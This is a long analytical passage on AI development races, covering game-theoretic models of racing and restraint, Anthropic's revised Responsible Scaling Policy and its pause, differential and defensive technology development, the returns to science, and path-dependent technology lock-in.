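Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same level of enmity. Wei Dai, the critic of the strategy-stealing assumption, devised a small game in which two players differ in how much they mind losing to each other, and the outcome is rather different.

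At most one of two players, A and B, can win. A values its own win at 3 and B's win at 2, while B values its own win at 3 and A's win at 0. Both value a disaster at 0. A moves first and can press a button, pass, or surrender. Pressing ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance of disaster. If A surrenders, B wins. If A passes, B has the same three options, and pressing gives B a 60% chance of winning, with a 40% chance of disaster. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

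To solve the game, start from the last decision and work backwards. On its turn, B can expect 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing, 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from passing and nothing from surrendering. It presses. A can foresee this, so its own options are worth:

- press: 0.6 × 3 = 1.8
- pass, after which B presses: 0.6 × 2 = 1.2
- surrender: 2

A surrenders. Nobody touches the button, and B wins without having done anything at all.

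In *Racing to the Precipice*, a conflict of interest creates a risk of disaster that both sides bear. In the button game, that risk is zero, and only A is worse off because of the conflict. Both players have the same button with the same odds, and A goes first. B's only advantage is that it would rather press than take an even chance of losing.

A can't gain this advantage by imitation. It could announce that it will press the button, but it would be bluffing, since it prefers a certain 2 to an expected 1.8. Christiano listed recklessness among the ways copying might fail, because someone who minds destruction less can take risks that others are unwilling to copy. In the button game, the reckless player may gain the advantage without having to take those risks.

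If A also values B's win at 0, B still presses on its turn. Passing and surrendering are now both worth nothing to A, while pressing is still worth 1.8. A therefore presses at once, and the world faces a 40% risk of disaster. A does this because it now considers B's victory worthless, not because it has become more reckless.

Even the peaceful version of the game depends on A moving first, in which case A would willingly surrender. If B moves first, it knows that a cautious A would pass, because for A an even chance of 3 or 2 is worth 2.5. Pressing is then worth 1.8 to B and passing is worth 1.5, so B presses immediately and the world faces the risk anyway.

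### Races in which restraint pays if others join

If both players have A's original values, neither presses. The player who moves second gets 2.5 from passing and 1.8 from pressing, so passes. The player who moves first can rely on that and passes too. They need some confidence about each other's values, but not a treaty or an inspector.

Let v be the value a player puts on the other's win. If the other player is sure to pass, passing is worth 1.5 + 0.5v and pressing is worth 1.8, so passing is better when v is above 0.6. If the other player is sure to press on the next turn, moving first and surrendering is worth v, so surrendering is better than pressing only when v is above 1.8.

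| Value of the other's win | If the other will pass | If the other will press |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.6 | press | press |
| between 0.6 and 1.8 | pass | press |
| above 1.8 | pass | surrender |

A player in the top row always does better by pressing, so it would press even if it were guaranteed that its rival would not. A player in the middle row presses only because it expects its rival to, and would stop if it had good reason to expect otherwise. Since both kinds of player in this table press, the fact that a developer is racing doesn't show that it wants to race.

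Game theorists call the two kinds of race a *prisoner's dilemma* and a *stag hunt*. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In a stag hunt, holding back is the best choice for anyone who expects the others to hold back too. (The name comes from a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, and each is tempted to settle for a hare if he doubts the rest.) An agreement to end a prisoner's dilemma needs some way to punish or prevent cheating, because each side gains by cheating, while in a stag hunt the sides need only be assured that the others will hold back.

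The kind of race can depend on how finely the participants can adjust their behaviour. In the two-team example from *Racing to the Precipice*, complete safety is not an equilibrium because a team gains by cutting its safety from 1 to 0.82 when its rival is completely safe. If the only options were complete safety and 0.5, a team that dropped to 0.5 against a completely safe rival would win seven times in eight, but half of its wins would be disasters. Its expected payoff would be 0.44, compared with 0.50 for staying safe. Mutual safety would therefore be stable, and the race would be a stag hunt.

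The teams have reason to start cutting safety, but not to abandon it all at once. For this reason alone, a standard with a few coarse levels could help, provided that the teams can't secretly settle between them.

### Is the long-run contest close to unit-sum?

Wei Dai offered his game as a simple explanation of why copying a rival's strategy fails even for people who care only about outcomes. The argument for copying assumes a unit-sum game, and the button game isn't one, since a disaster leaves both players with nothing. He found it strange that the idea had so much influence in AI safety when technological races are plainly not zero-sum. (A zero-sum game is mathematically equivalent to a unit-sum one.)

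Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, defended a narrower claim. He argued that if people have almost entirely solved alignment, the situation is mostly unit-sum for those who care about the very long run. They mostly care about long-run resources, such as stars, and the total is about the same whoever wins, so one side's gain is roughly the other's loss. He allowed for a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that would destroy everything it reached. He also agreed that copying doesn't work while alignment is unsolved, and that even afterwards people might have to defend themselves in ways they dislike, such as living in a sealed bunker to survive engineered diseases.

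Wei Dai replied that even in the distant future, the amount of resources to be shared isn't fixed. Wars could destroy some of them, and the possibility of war lets one side threaten mutual destruction, a threat that a more altruistic side can't make credibly. He also cited the economist Robin Hanson's argument that rival colonists may use up resources in the rush to claim more.

He illustrated the last point with two players who each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each decides how much of its half to burn on the effort, and they divide the second galaxy in proportion to what they have burned. If A burns a and B burns b, A ends up with

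(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b)

When each player responds optimally to the other, both burn 0.25, half of what they own. They split the second galaxy equally and finish with 0.75 each. If both had burned the same trivial amount, they would still have split it equally and finished with almost 1 each. The race burns a quarter of the total resources without changing either player's share at any point.

Greenblatt doubted that burning more resources would gain anyone much. He said he hadn't looked into it seriously, but his understanding was that a tiny fraction of available resources is enough to send enormous numbers of probes at close to the maximum speed. Another commenter added that nothing travels faster than light, so beyond a certain point more energy adds almost no speed. Wei Dai agreed about speed but thought a colonist could still gain by sending more ships.

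The toy model fits either view, depending on how strongly spending affects the division. If the players divide the second galaxy in proportion to spending raised to a power r, each burns r/4 of it in equilibrium. Setting r = 1 gives Wei Dai's result. At r = 0.1, extra spending makes little difference, so each burns only 5% of its half and the contest is close to unit-sum, as Greenblatt says. Nobody knows which value describes the colonisation of galaxies, and I don't see how anyone could find out soon.

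This matters less for the pace of AI development than it might seem, because Greenblatt's claim is about a world in which people have already solved alignment, and a race makes it less likely that they ever will. In the version of the button game where each player cares only about its own win, the payoffs add up to 3 whichever player wins. The contest is therefore constant-sum except when there is a disaster, and the players run a 40% risk of one.

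Greenblatt also thought that rivals with the values he expects would find it easy to negotiate. Wei Dai answered that negotiation is easy in his game too. The players take no risks and reach an outcome that neither could improve on without hurting the other, but the cautious player still does worse than the other.

### Would loyal AI advisers help?

An AI adviser to B that works through the game correctly will tell B to press, and a perfectly loyal one will help B press well, because loyalty doesn't change what B wants. People often hope instead that AI systems will help their owners out of such traps. The essay *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, for instance, expects truthful advisers to warn leaders away from ruinous competition.

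Advisers can help when people are racing because they misjudge the risk. B presses because it believes pressing succeeds 60% of the time. If its adviser shows that the true figure is 45%, pressing is worth only 1.35 and B prefers to pass. B passes whenever the chance of success is below one half. Honest advice could therefore slow company leaders down considerably if they underestimate the danger, but it would speed them up if they overestimate it.

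Better information about rivals is less clearly helpful. An adviser that estimates every competitor's progress moves the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* from ignorance towards knowledge of each other's capabilities. With two hostile teams and μ = 1, that raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 67%.

The effect also depends on how an adviser interprets its client's wishes. In the comments under Christiano's post on strategy-stealing, Wei Dai argued that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do much worse than one that understands the user's real goals and plans far ahead to achieve them, especially when unaligned systems can exploit those mistakes. He saw a basic tension between keeping an AI *corrigible* (able to be corrected and controlled by its user) and making it competitive. Christiano replied that he meant the preferences a user would have on reflection. A user who wants money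 also wants to stay in control of the company that makes it, and a good assistant acts on both wishes.

Suppose that, in a race, B's chief executive says a rival's victory would be worthless, but on reflection would value it at 1 on the scale of the button game. An assistant that acts on the stated view would press the button, while one that acts on the considered view would pass, because 1 is above the threshold of 0.6. Acting on the considered view would therefore change the incentives, but only if the executive is less hostile to the rival after reflection. If the executive still prefers the gamble after thinking it through, the assistant would press.

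Christiano worried more about people handing their resources to an unaligned AI that "seemed like a good idea at the time" than about people dropping out of the competition. A developer under pressure to race has to decide how much to trust an AI adviser before testing is finished. The developers who would gain most from a loyal adviser may have the least time to test whether theirs is loyal.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

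In February 2026 Anthropic, which had often presented itself as the careful developer, gave up its best-known commitment to restraint and published its reasons. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in September 2023, is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

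Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer contains this pledge. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The main reason Anthropic gives for dropping its promise to pause dangerous AI development is that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark reprinted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining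 safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. With such uncertain evidence, it had a weak case for asking others to act. Governments had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the safeguards that the old policy would have required at higher levels. RAND had concluded that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

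The old pledge always had conditions. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, trace an escape clause through its earlier versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent measures. By their account, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could weaken if rivals didn't match them, but since the 2026 change it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

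An appendix to version 3.0 describes when Anthropic would still delay. The commitments apply to "highly capable" models, which could, for example, compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed. It will stop delaying once it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the same argument about their own, it will delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

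In these cases, a company gives up little by holding back. A company with a long lead can pause without losing first place, and a company whose rivals are all careful is in a stag hunt where the other players are already cooperating. The appendix contains no promise to delay in a close race against a careless rival. The leading American companies are seldom far apart, so a close race is the most likely case.

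### Was Anthropic right?

The answer depends largely on what its rivals are like. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, doesn't think the prisoner's dilemma describes the current situation. He believes some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity rather than a warning. Rivals like this resemble B in the button game, and pausing for them achieves nothing. He also expects that a company that stopped and raised the alarm would look deluded, and that its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He doesn't rule out a unilateral pause in future, but thinks nobody can specify in advance when one would be wise.

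This is a fair argument against an unconditional pledge to pause, but a weaker argument that Anthropic's continued presence at the frontier makes the world safer, since every developer can say the same about itself. If four companies each believe they are the responsible one, all four will conclude that they must keep up. One critic of Karnofsky's defence argued that a company isn't careful by nature, and that once it moves as fast as the least careful developer, there is little reason to still call it careful.

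Williams and Freund think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking it would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps intervention by regulators. In their view, an actual pause would also have been a credible signal of danger, and a report that calls the risk unacceptable but justifies going ahead would not have the same effect. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse, and say that if Anthropic believes only collective action can work, it should press harder for regulation.

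But they came to view the policy as a whole more favourably. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they would rather it said so than made a promise it would not keep. The old pledge also gave the company a reason to deny that its models had crossed a threshold, since admitting this could trigger a pause. Version 3.0 requires regular risk reports, which also cover internal models that could pose significant additional risks. However, Anthropic still largely evaluates itself, because independent review is required only under narrow conditions.

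In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some conclude no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything. Several people said Anthropic employees had assured them the policy would bind the company. Karnofsky answered that he had never seen such policies as a route to a voluntary pause, though he wished the original policy hadn't given so strong an impression of a unilateral commitment.

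Whether or not the complaint is fair, the loss of trust affects the race. In a stag hunt, developers hold back because they expect others to. Each time a company withdraws a public promise, its rivals have a reason to trust the next one less, and a developer that would have held back may press ahead.

In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, even where its policy didn't require it. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps the appendix on competitors. Anthropic used its freedom to pause for the six-week pretraining delay it announced in November. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety projects, mainly from teams that train and run its models, and is now moving more than 100 additional employees. Scripps News'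 *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained AI for research on future models.

The delay may have hurt the company less than a simple race model implies. Amodei argues that careful conduct attracts recruits. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, restraint helps a company hire, which offsets some of the harm from delay and gives rivals a reason to follow. His own hiring experience is some evidence for this, but he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares also rose on the news of the delay. Investors may have approved of the caution,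 or may just have judged that six weeks would not harm the business.

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Six weeks is shorter than most estimates of the gap between American and Chinese developers. Anthropic has not yet had to choose publicly between accepting a delay it thought necessary and keeping its place at the frontier.

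## Can a group choose which technologies get built?

A developer that cannot slow frontier AI development can still choose what its own staff work on, as Anthropic did when it moved employees to safety projects. But the world's mix of technologies depends mostly on researchers with other employers and funders. A group that wants more of one technology and less of another has to know what attracts those researchers to a problem and how they will react when the group changes its priorities.

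### What steers research when nobody is in charge

When research is a business, inventors work on the technologies they expect to bring the highest returns. In *Directed Technical Change* (2002), the economist Daron Acemoglu modelled how those returns depend on the supply of different factors of production, such as skilled and unskilled labour. The *price effect* favours inventions that help a scarce factor, because they are used to make expensive products and so earn more per sale. The opposing *market size effect* favours inventions that help an abundant factor, because they have more users.

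Which force is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily producers can replace one factor with the other. If the number of skilled workers doubles relative to unskilled ones and existing technology stays the same, the profit from inventing tools for skilled workers, relative to tools for unskilled ones, changes by a factor of 2^((σ−1)/σ). At σ = 2, this relative profit rises by 41%, because the larger market matters more. At σ = 0.5, it halves, because unskilled work has become so expensive that tools that save it are more profitable.

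The theory suggests that a group can influence research through what it buys. If it promises to buy a protective product that hardly anyone buys now, it creates most of its market. Refusing to buy a popular product has less effect, because the group removes only its own demand and any fall in the price attracts other buyers.

High returns can also attract more researchers than a field can use. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) show in *On the Direction of Innovation* that this happens in a competitive market even when inventors receive the full social value of their inventions. Their simplest case has two researchers and two unsolved problems. Suppose one solution is worth 10 and the other 6, and each researcher independently has a 50% chance of solving the problem they work on. If they work on different problems, the expected value of their work is 5 + 3 = 8. If both choose the more valuable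 problem, the chance that at least one solves it is 75%, so the expected value is 7.5.

Both researchers still choose the better problem, because each expects half of 7.5, or 3.75, from it and would get only 3 by switching. The second researcher to join adds just 2.5 to the total. The other 1.25 of that researcher's 3.75 comes from the first researcher's expected share.

Hopenhayn and Squintani roughly calculate that, with many researchers and many problems, the best allocation of researchers could be worth up to about 20% more than the market's. This assumes that researchers stop working once somebody solves their problem. If they can move to other problems, the losses may be far larger. Each success forces the losing competitors to start again on another problem, at a cost. Competitors also rush to the best problems before others solve them, whereas a planner would recognize that a good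 problem left open this year is still worth solving next year.

Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, find that firms race each other to finish easy projects even when harder ones would be more valuable. Firms also work on difficult inventions when they can keep more of the value for themselves. Patents and prizes may not correct these biases, because they reward inventions that somebody made, while the right correction depends on those nobody made. In another version of the abstract, reproduced on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), Bryan and Lemus warn that such policies may be worse than no policy.

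The crowding that Hopenhayn and Squintani describe may disappear if researchers can switch projects freely and never duplicate each other's work, as Bryan and Lemus assume. It can then be best for everyone to work on the most valuable problem together. AI laboratories do duplicate much of each other's work, so the model with crowding probably fits them better.

The Covid-19 pandemic suddenly created a very large prize for medical research. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Crises and the Direction of Innovation*, compared work on vaccines with work on treatments, and new compounds with repurposed ones. The high payoffs attracted more firms, and the extra competition pushed them towards inventions that were quicker to finish but less promising. If AI research responds the same way, a bigger prize would speed it up and tilt it towards projects that a laboratory can finish before its rivals.

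Crowding makes it harder for a group to hold back a popular technology by withdrawing its researchers. When they leave, those who remain have a better chance of winning the prize, which attracts others until the field is no more rewarding than the alternatives.

### Differential technology development

If leaving a dangerous field achieves little, a group might do better to speed up technologies that protect against its dangers. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) named this strategy "differential technological development". Bostrom, a philosopher, thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because people get around bans. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but not for a self-replicating weapon, which could spread after a single escape.

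But people can influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in which order. *Differential technological development* means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. Bostrom wanted vaccines, sensors and protective gear to come before biological weapons, and defences against tiny self-replicating machines to come before many independent powers could build the machines.

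Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues brought the idea into research policy in *Differential technology development* (2022). They took climate policy as their model, where low-emission technologies reduce the harm that other technologies do. They distinguish *risk-increasing* technologies from three kinds that reduce risk. A *safety* technology modifies the risky one, a *defensive* technology protects against it without changing it, and a *substitute* provides similar benefits with less risk. For a coal-fired power station, these could be carbon-capture equipment, a sea wall, and a solar farm. For a general AI agent that could help somebody design a virus, they could be training that makes it refuse, a stockpile of vaccines, and a narrow program that predicts protein shapes but cannot plan or act.

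The strategy requires someone who can predict a technology's effects and speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible. The original version of *Differential technology development* (2022) argued that the strategy can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology, as solar farms do more than a century after the first coal-fired power stations. It called the strategy a principle of responsible innovation. The 2023 revision more modestly presents it as one way to generate policy options, which then need a broader assessment.

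### Adding a technology and removing one

Suppose the world's research effort is 100 units a year, with 2 going to protective technologies and 98 to risky ones. A group with 10 of those units starts with the same mix, so it puts 0.2 into protective work and 9.8 into risky work. If the group moves its 9.8 risky units to protective work, the world's protective effort rises almost sixfold, from 2 to 11.8, and its risky effort falls by 10%, from 98 to 88.2.

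The same 9.8 units account for both changes. They matter more to protection only because so few people worked on it before. If protective work is initially a fraction f of everyone's research, a group with a share s multiplies it by

1 + s(1 − f)/f

and reduces risky work by the fraction s, whatever f is. For a group with 10% of the world's research effort:

| Protective work as a percentage of all research, before the change | Protective effort is multiplied by | Risky effort falls by |
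|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.9 | 10% |
| 10% | 1.9 | 10% |
| 20% | 1.4 | 10% |
| 50% | 1.1 | 10% |

If progress again grows with the square root of effort, protective technology advances about 2.4 times as fast as before, and risky technology slows by about 5%.

Other people's reactions weaken both effects. Suppose protective research is profitable, and the group's arrival drives everyone else out of it and into risky work. Protective effort is then 10 units instead of 11.8, still five times the original. If rivals hire new people to replace half of the effort the group withdrew from risky work, risky effort falls by only 5%.

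A group that gave up all its risky work would also leave the race for the frontier, and might lose its share of influence. If it instead moves only a tenth of its risky effort, or 0.98 units, to protective work, the world's protective effort still rises by 49% and the world's risky effort falls by 1%. The group stays in the race with nine-tenths of its earlier risky effort.

Bostrom similarly wrote in 2002 that, at the time, a million dollars could greatly increase research on existential risks but would do very little for world peace.

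A modest group can therefore get a neglected technology built, but it cannot remove a popular one. It would need half of the world's research to halve risky effort just by withdrawing. It can partly overcome this limit by developing a substitute good enough to take customers away. Cheap solar power, for example, shrinks the market for coal and so reduces the reward for improving coal technology, which is Acemoglu's market size effect in reverse. But buyers have to want the substitute, and customers who want an agent to run their office will not switch to a narrow AI program that is safer but does less.

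### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, won the idea a wider following with his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He calls his version *d/acc*. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, quotes him as saying that the "d" stands for "defensive", or perhaps "decentralized" or "differential". ChainCatcher, another such outlet, describes the aim as changing the direction of acceleration without slowing down. Buterin argues that the darkest periods of history often come when attackers have a large advantage over defenders, for instance when it is easier to make a virus than to develop a vaccine.

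Buterin differs from Bostrom in wanting protection that leaves power decentralized. Bostrom counted surveillance among the technologies to promote because it would help enforce regulations.

Investors have taken up defensive acceleration on a small scale. The start-up incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme inspired by the essay, according to 80,000 Hours. Its co-founder Matt Clifford, who helped lead the first international AI Safety Summit, ranks defensive acceleration among the most important ideas in the world.

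*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives a pessimistic assessment of whether defensive acceleration could prevent catastrophe if governments regulate AI only lightly. The defences would have to work in every relevant area, including against every weapon of mass destruction. If there are five such areas and the defences in each have an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is only 59%. The paper says the approach could still avert some of the risks, which may be the best result available to a group with a modest share.

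Buterin, too, proposes more than defence. ChainCatcher (2025) reports that in a follow-up essay he proposed legal liability for those who use, deploy and develop AI, and a worldwide "soft pause" that would work through industrial hardware and could cut global computing power by 90 to 99%. No group could achieve such a cut by redirecting its own research.

### Can anyone separate useful technology from harmful technology?

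All these strategies assume that somebody can tell protective work from risky work. The mathematician John von Neumann doubted this in his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, quoted in Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024). He wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Officials had tried to keep secret military science apart from open science, he noted, and had succeeded for perhaps five years at a time. He expected any division of a field into useful and harmful subjects to dissolve within a decade. He thought only an end to all technological progress would work in the long run, and he could hardly imagine an industrial civilization accepting that.

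Clancy replies that a few years could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform the world. A vaccine that arrives five years before the weapon it protects against is worth having even if the knowledge behind it later helps weapon-makers.

Von Neumann was also arguing against suppression. Banning a line of research means defining what the ban covers and enforcing it forever, while people who fund more vaccines only need to be right that the extra work will help defenders more than attackers.

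Even that can be hard to judge. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Michael Nielsen, Astera Institute, 2024) lists technologies that thoughtful people confidently classify in opposite ways. A shield against nuclear missiles looks defensive, but a country that has one may be readier to strike first. Vaccines can be part of a plan for biological warfare. In 2002, Bostrom himself recommended getting superintelligence early because it would help defend against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence protective. The classification seems to depend partly on which danger people are worried about at the time.

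Nielsen keeps the strategy but wants funders to reassess their classifications regularly and get independent opinions. He also thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, since a lock on a door is useful even though it won't stop a determined burglar.

### Safety research that makes AI more capable

In AI, a single piece of research often serves both purposes. Christiano and other alignment researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. The method makes models better at following instructions and refusing harmful requests. It also helped turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for.

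Suppose each unit of protective work also advances risky technology as much as k units of risky work. When the group with 10 units changes its priorities, the effective effort behind risky technology goes from 98 + 2k to 88.2 + 11.8k. At k = 0.5 it falls from 99 to 94.1, a reduction of about 5%, compared with 10% at k = 0. Moving researchers from capability to safety therefore slows risky technology as long as k is below 1, meaning that safety research advances capability less than capability research does.

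New money for safety has a different effect, because it takes nobody away from risky work. If a donor adds 9.8 units of protective effort at k = 0.5, the effective effort behind risky technology *rises* by 5%. That may still be worthwhile for almost six times as much protection.

Human feedback may be a case where k was above 1, since a product that sells also attracts investors and rival developers. Its defenders can answer that somebody else would soon have found the method, so alignment researchers brought the boom forward only slightly, but nobody can test this. A cautious funder can at least favour topics where k is probably low, such as protecting a model's weights from thieves, which does little to make the model more capable.

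### Will the protection arrive in time?

Increasing protective work almost sixfold helps little if the danger still comes first. Suppose protection takes 100 units of work to complete, and the danger appears after 980 units of risky work. With the original mix, the danger comes after 10 years and the protection after 50. If the group moves its 10 units to protective work, the protection comes after 8.5 years and the danger after 11.1. But if everyone else then doubles their risky effort, the danger comes after 5.6 years, almost three years before the protection.

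Adding researchers can't shorten every step. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the interval between important new AI capabilities with the time it takes to assess each one and respond. Developers can make some software changes quickly, but testing, new standards and changes to institutions may take longer. According to the paper, a slow response does not prove that existing safeguards are inadequate, because they may already cover the new behaviour, or a developer may delay deployment until better controls are ready. However, the gap between capability and control widens if capability grows faster.

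Some safety research also has to wait for the systems it is meant to make safe. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that many alignment experiments need AI models, and that researchers can't be sure early on which techniques the first superintelligent system will use. Protective work that a group finishes ten years ahead may therefore not apply to the system that gets built.

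The size of the problem can also change with how fast a technology expands. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a harmful technology that people may find ways to make safe, but whose harms are harder to mitigate once it operates on a large scale. Expanding it slowly gives a society time to work on the harms while they are easier to fix. A group that supplies protection depends on this speed but cannot set it.

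Delay can also increase risk, if AI would protect people from other dangers. McAleese guesses that a superintelligent system built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment work lowers that chance by about one percentage point. A year's delay then reduces total risk if other dangers add less than one point during that year. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers add only about 0.0001 points a year, but engineered viruses could add far more. Someone who fears biotechnology more than AI might therefore want AI sooner, though McAleese calls his estimates very uncertain.

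### The case against slowing science in general

Someone who has given up on separating dangerous technologies from harmless ones might prefer to slow science as a whole. In the example with 100 units, a general cut of 10% would also reduce protective effort, from 2 units to 1.8, and it would reduce the ordinary benefits of science. Clancy, then a research fellow at the funder Open Philanthropy, published an estimate of the size of those benefits in 2023 and revised it in 2024.

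He compares an average dollar spent on science with a dollar given to somebody who earns $50,000 a year. In his preferred model, which includes the long-run effects of science on income and health, the dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good.

He weighs this against the danger that science will soon let people engineer viruses much deadlier than natural ones. He assumes that the annual risk of a biological catastrophe jumps when this becomes possible, and that faster science makes it possible sooner. If there is no chance that civilization ends, the benefits of science outweigh the harm as long as the new dangers kill less than about 0.15% of the population a year, or roughly 12 million people at today's population.

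Clancy bases the size of the danger on a tournament in which 170 people, half of them subject experts and half *superforecasters* (people with a strong record of predicting near-term events), debated and forecast long-term risks. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that, by 2100, an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave 10.25%. Even if such a pandemic killed a tenth of humanity, the experts' figure would imply expected deaths of only about 0.013% of the population a year over the rest of the century, less than a tenth of Clancy's break-even level.

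Extinction makes the answer much less clear. The annual extinction risk Clancy derives from the experts' forecasts is 140 times the superforecasters' figure. In one version of his model, accelerating science does more harm than good on the experts' numbers if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. Only someone who puts an extremely high value on the distant future would object to accelerating science on the superforecasters' numbers. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but their record comes from short-term questions, so it is limited evidence about who is right on extinction.

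Faster growth might even lower the total risk. Clancy describes a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which societies spend more on safety as they become richer. Growth makes each year more dangerous for a while, but it can also shorten the dangerous period, because people are sooner rich enough to pay for much better protection.

Clancy left risks from AI out of his calculation, partly because he was studying the science that universities and public funders support, and large laboratories outside academia now drive AI progress. His estimate is a reason not to hold back medicine or physics for fear of what science in general might bring, but someone could accept it and still want to slow AI alone.

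## When do other people's early choices fix the path for everyone?

A group can pay to build a safer kind of AI system and still see it go unused, because the available chips, software and engineers all suit another kind that most developers chose years earlier. Economists call this kind of process *path-dependent* because its outcome depends on the order of earlier choices, including small or accidental ones. It ends in *lock-in* once no one acting alone would gain by switching to another technology.

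The economist Brian Arthur gives an example in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Cars arrive on an island all at once, and drivers may use either side of the road. Neither side is better, but each becomes safer as more drivers choose it. Once chance puts one side far enough ahead, everyone joins it. Nobody could have predicted which side that would be, and a driver who would have preferred the other side cannot change the outcome alone.

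### Arthur's model of competing technologies

Arthur modeled the idea in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order, and each makes a permanent choice on arrival. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Both technologies have *increasing returns*, meaning that each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for instance because experience with it leads to better versions.

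Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, works through the model with numbers. One type of adopter values A at 10 and B at 8, and the other type has the reverse values. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for everyone. Somebody who prefers B will therefore choose A when

8 + 0.1 × (adopters of A) > 10 + 0.1 × (adopters of B)

which happens once A leads by more than 20 adopters. If A has 80 adopters and B has 59, a person who prefers B gets 16 from A and only 15.9 from B. From then on both types choose A, and every new adopter makes A's lead larger.

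Before that point, each type follows its own taste, so each new adopter is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. If people who are exactly indifferent follow their natural taste, lock-in comes when either technology is 21 adopters ahead. This takes 441 adopters on average (21 squared). When A is ahead by x, its chance of winning is (21 + x)/42, so a lead of ten gives it a 74% chance.

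Technologies with *diminishing* returns behave differently. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as engineers use up the best sites for dams, which gives other sources of power a chance to catch up. The competitors then share the market, and the effects of early accidents average out.

### A committed minority, early and late

*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives a formula for unequal arrivals that also applies when some adopters always choose A, however far behind it is, and the rest are evenly divided as before.

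| Adopters committed to A | Chance that A reaches its threshold first |
|---|---|
| none | 50% |
| 1% | 60% |
| 2% | 70% |
| 5% | 89% |
| 10% | 99% |

A tenth of the adopters can therefore practically decide the outcome for everyone if they are there from the start and no similar group is committed to B.

The same tenth almost certainly changes nothing if it arrives when B is already 30 ahead. By then everyone else chooses B, so nine in ten newcomers extend its lead. The chance that the lead ever falls back to 20, where people who prefer A would start choosing it again, is about one in 3.5 billion. If the group arrives just as B's lead reaches 21, the chance is still one in nine, so the opportunity closes quickly but not all at once.

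A group that can make many adoptions in a row could still reverse the outcome. Settling the contest in A's favor takes 21 consecutive adoptions of A at the start, and 121 when B is 100 ahead.

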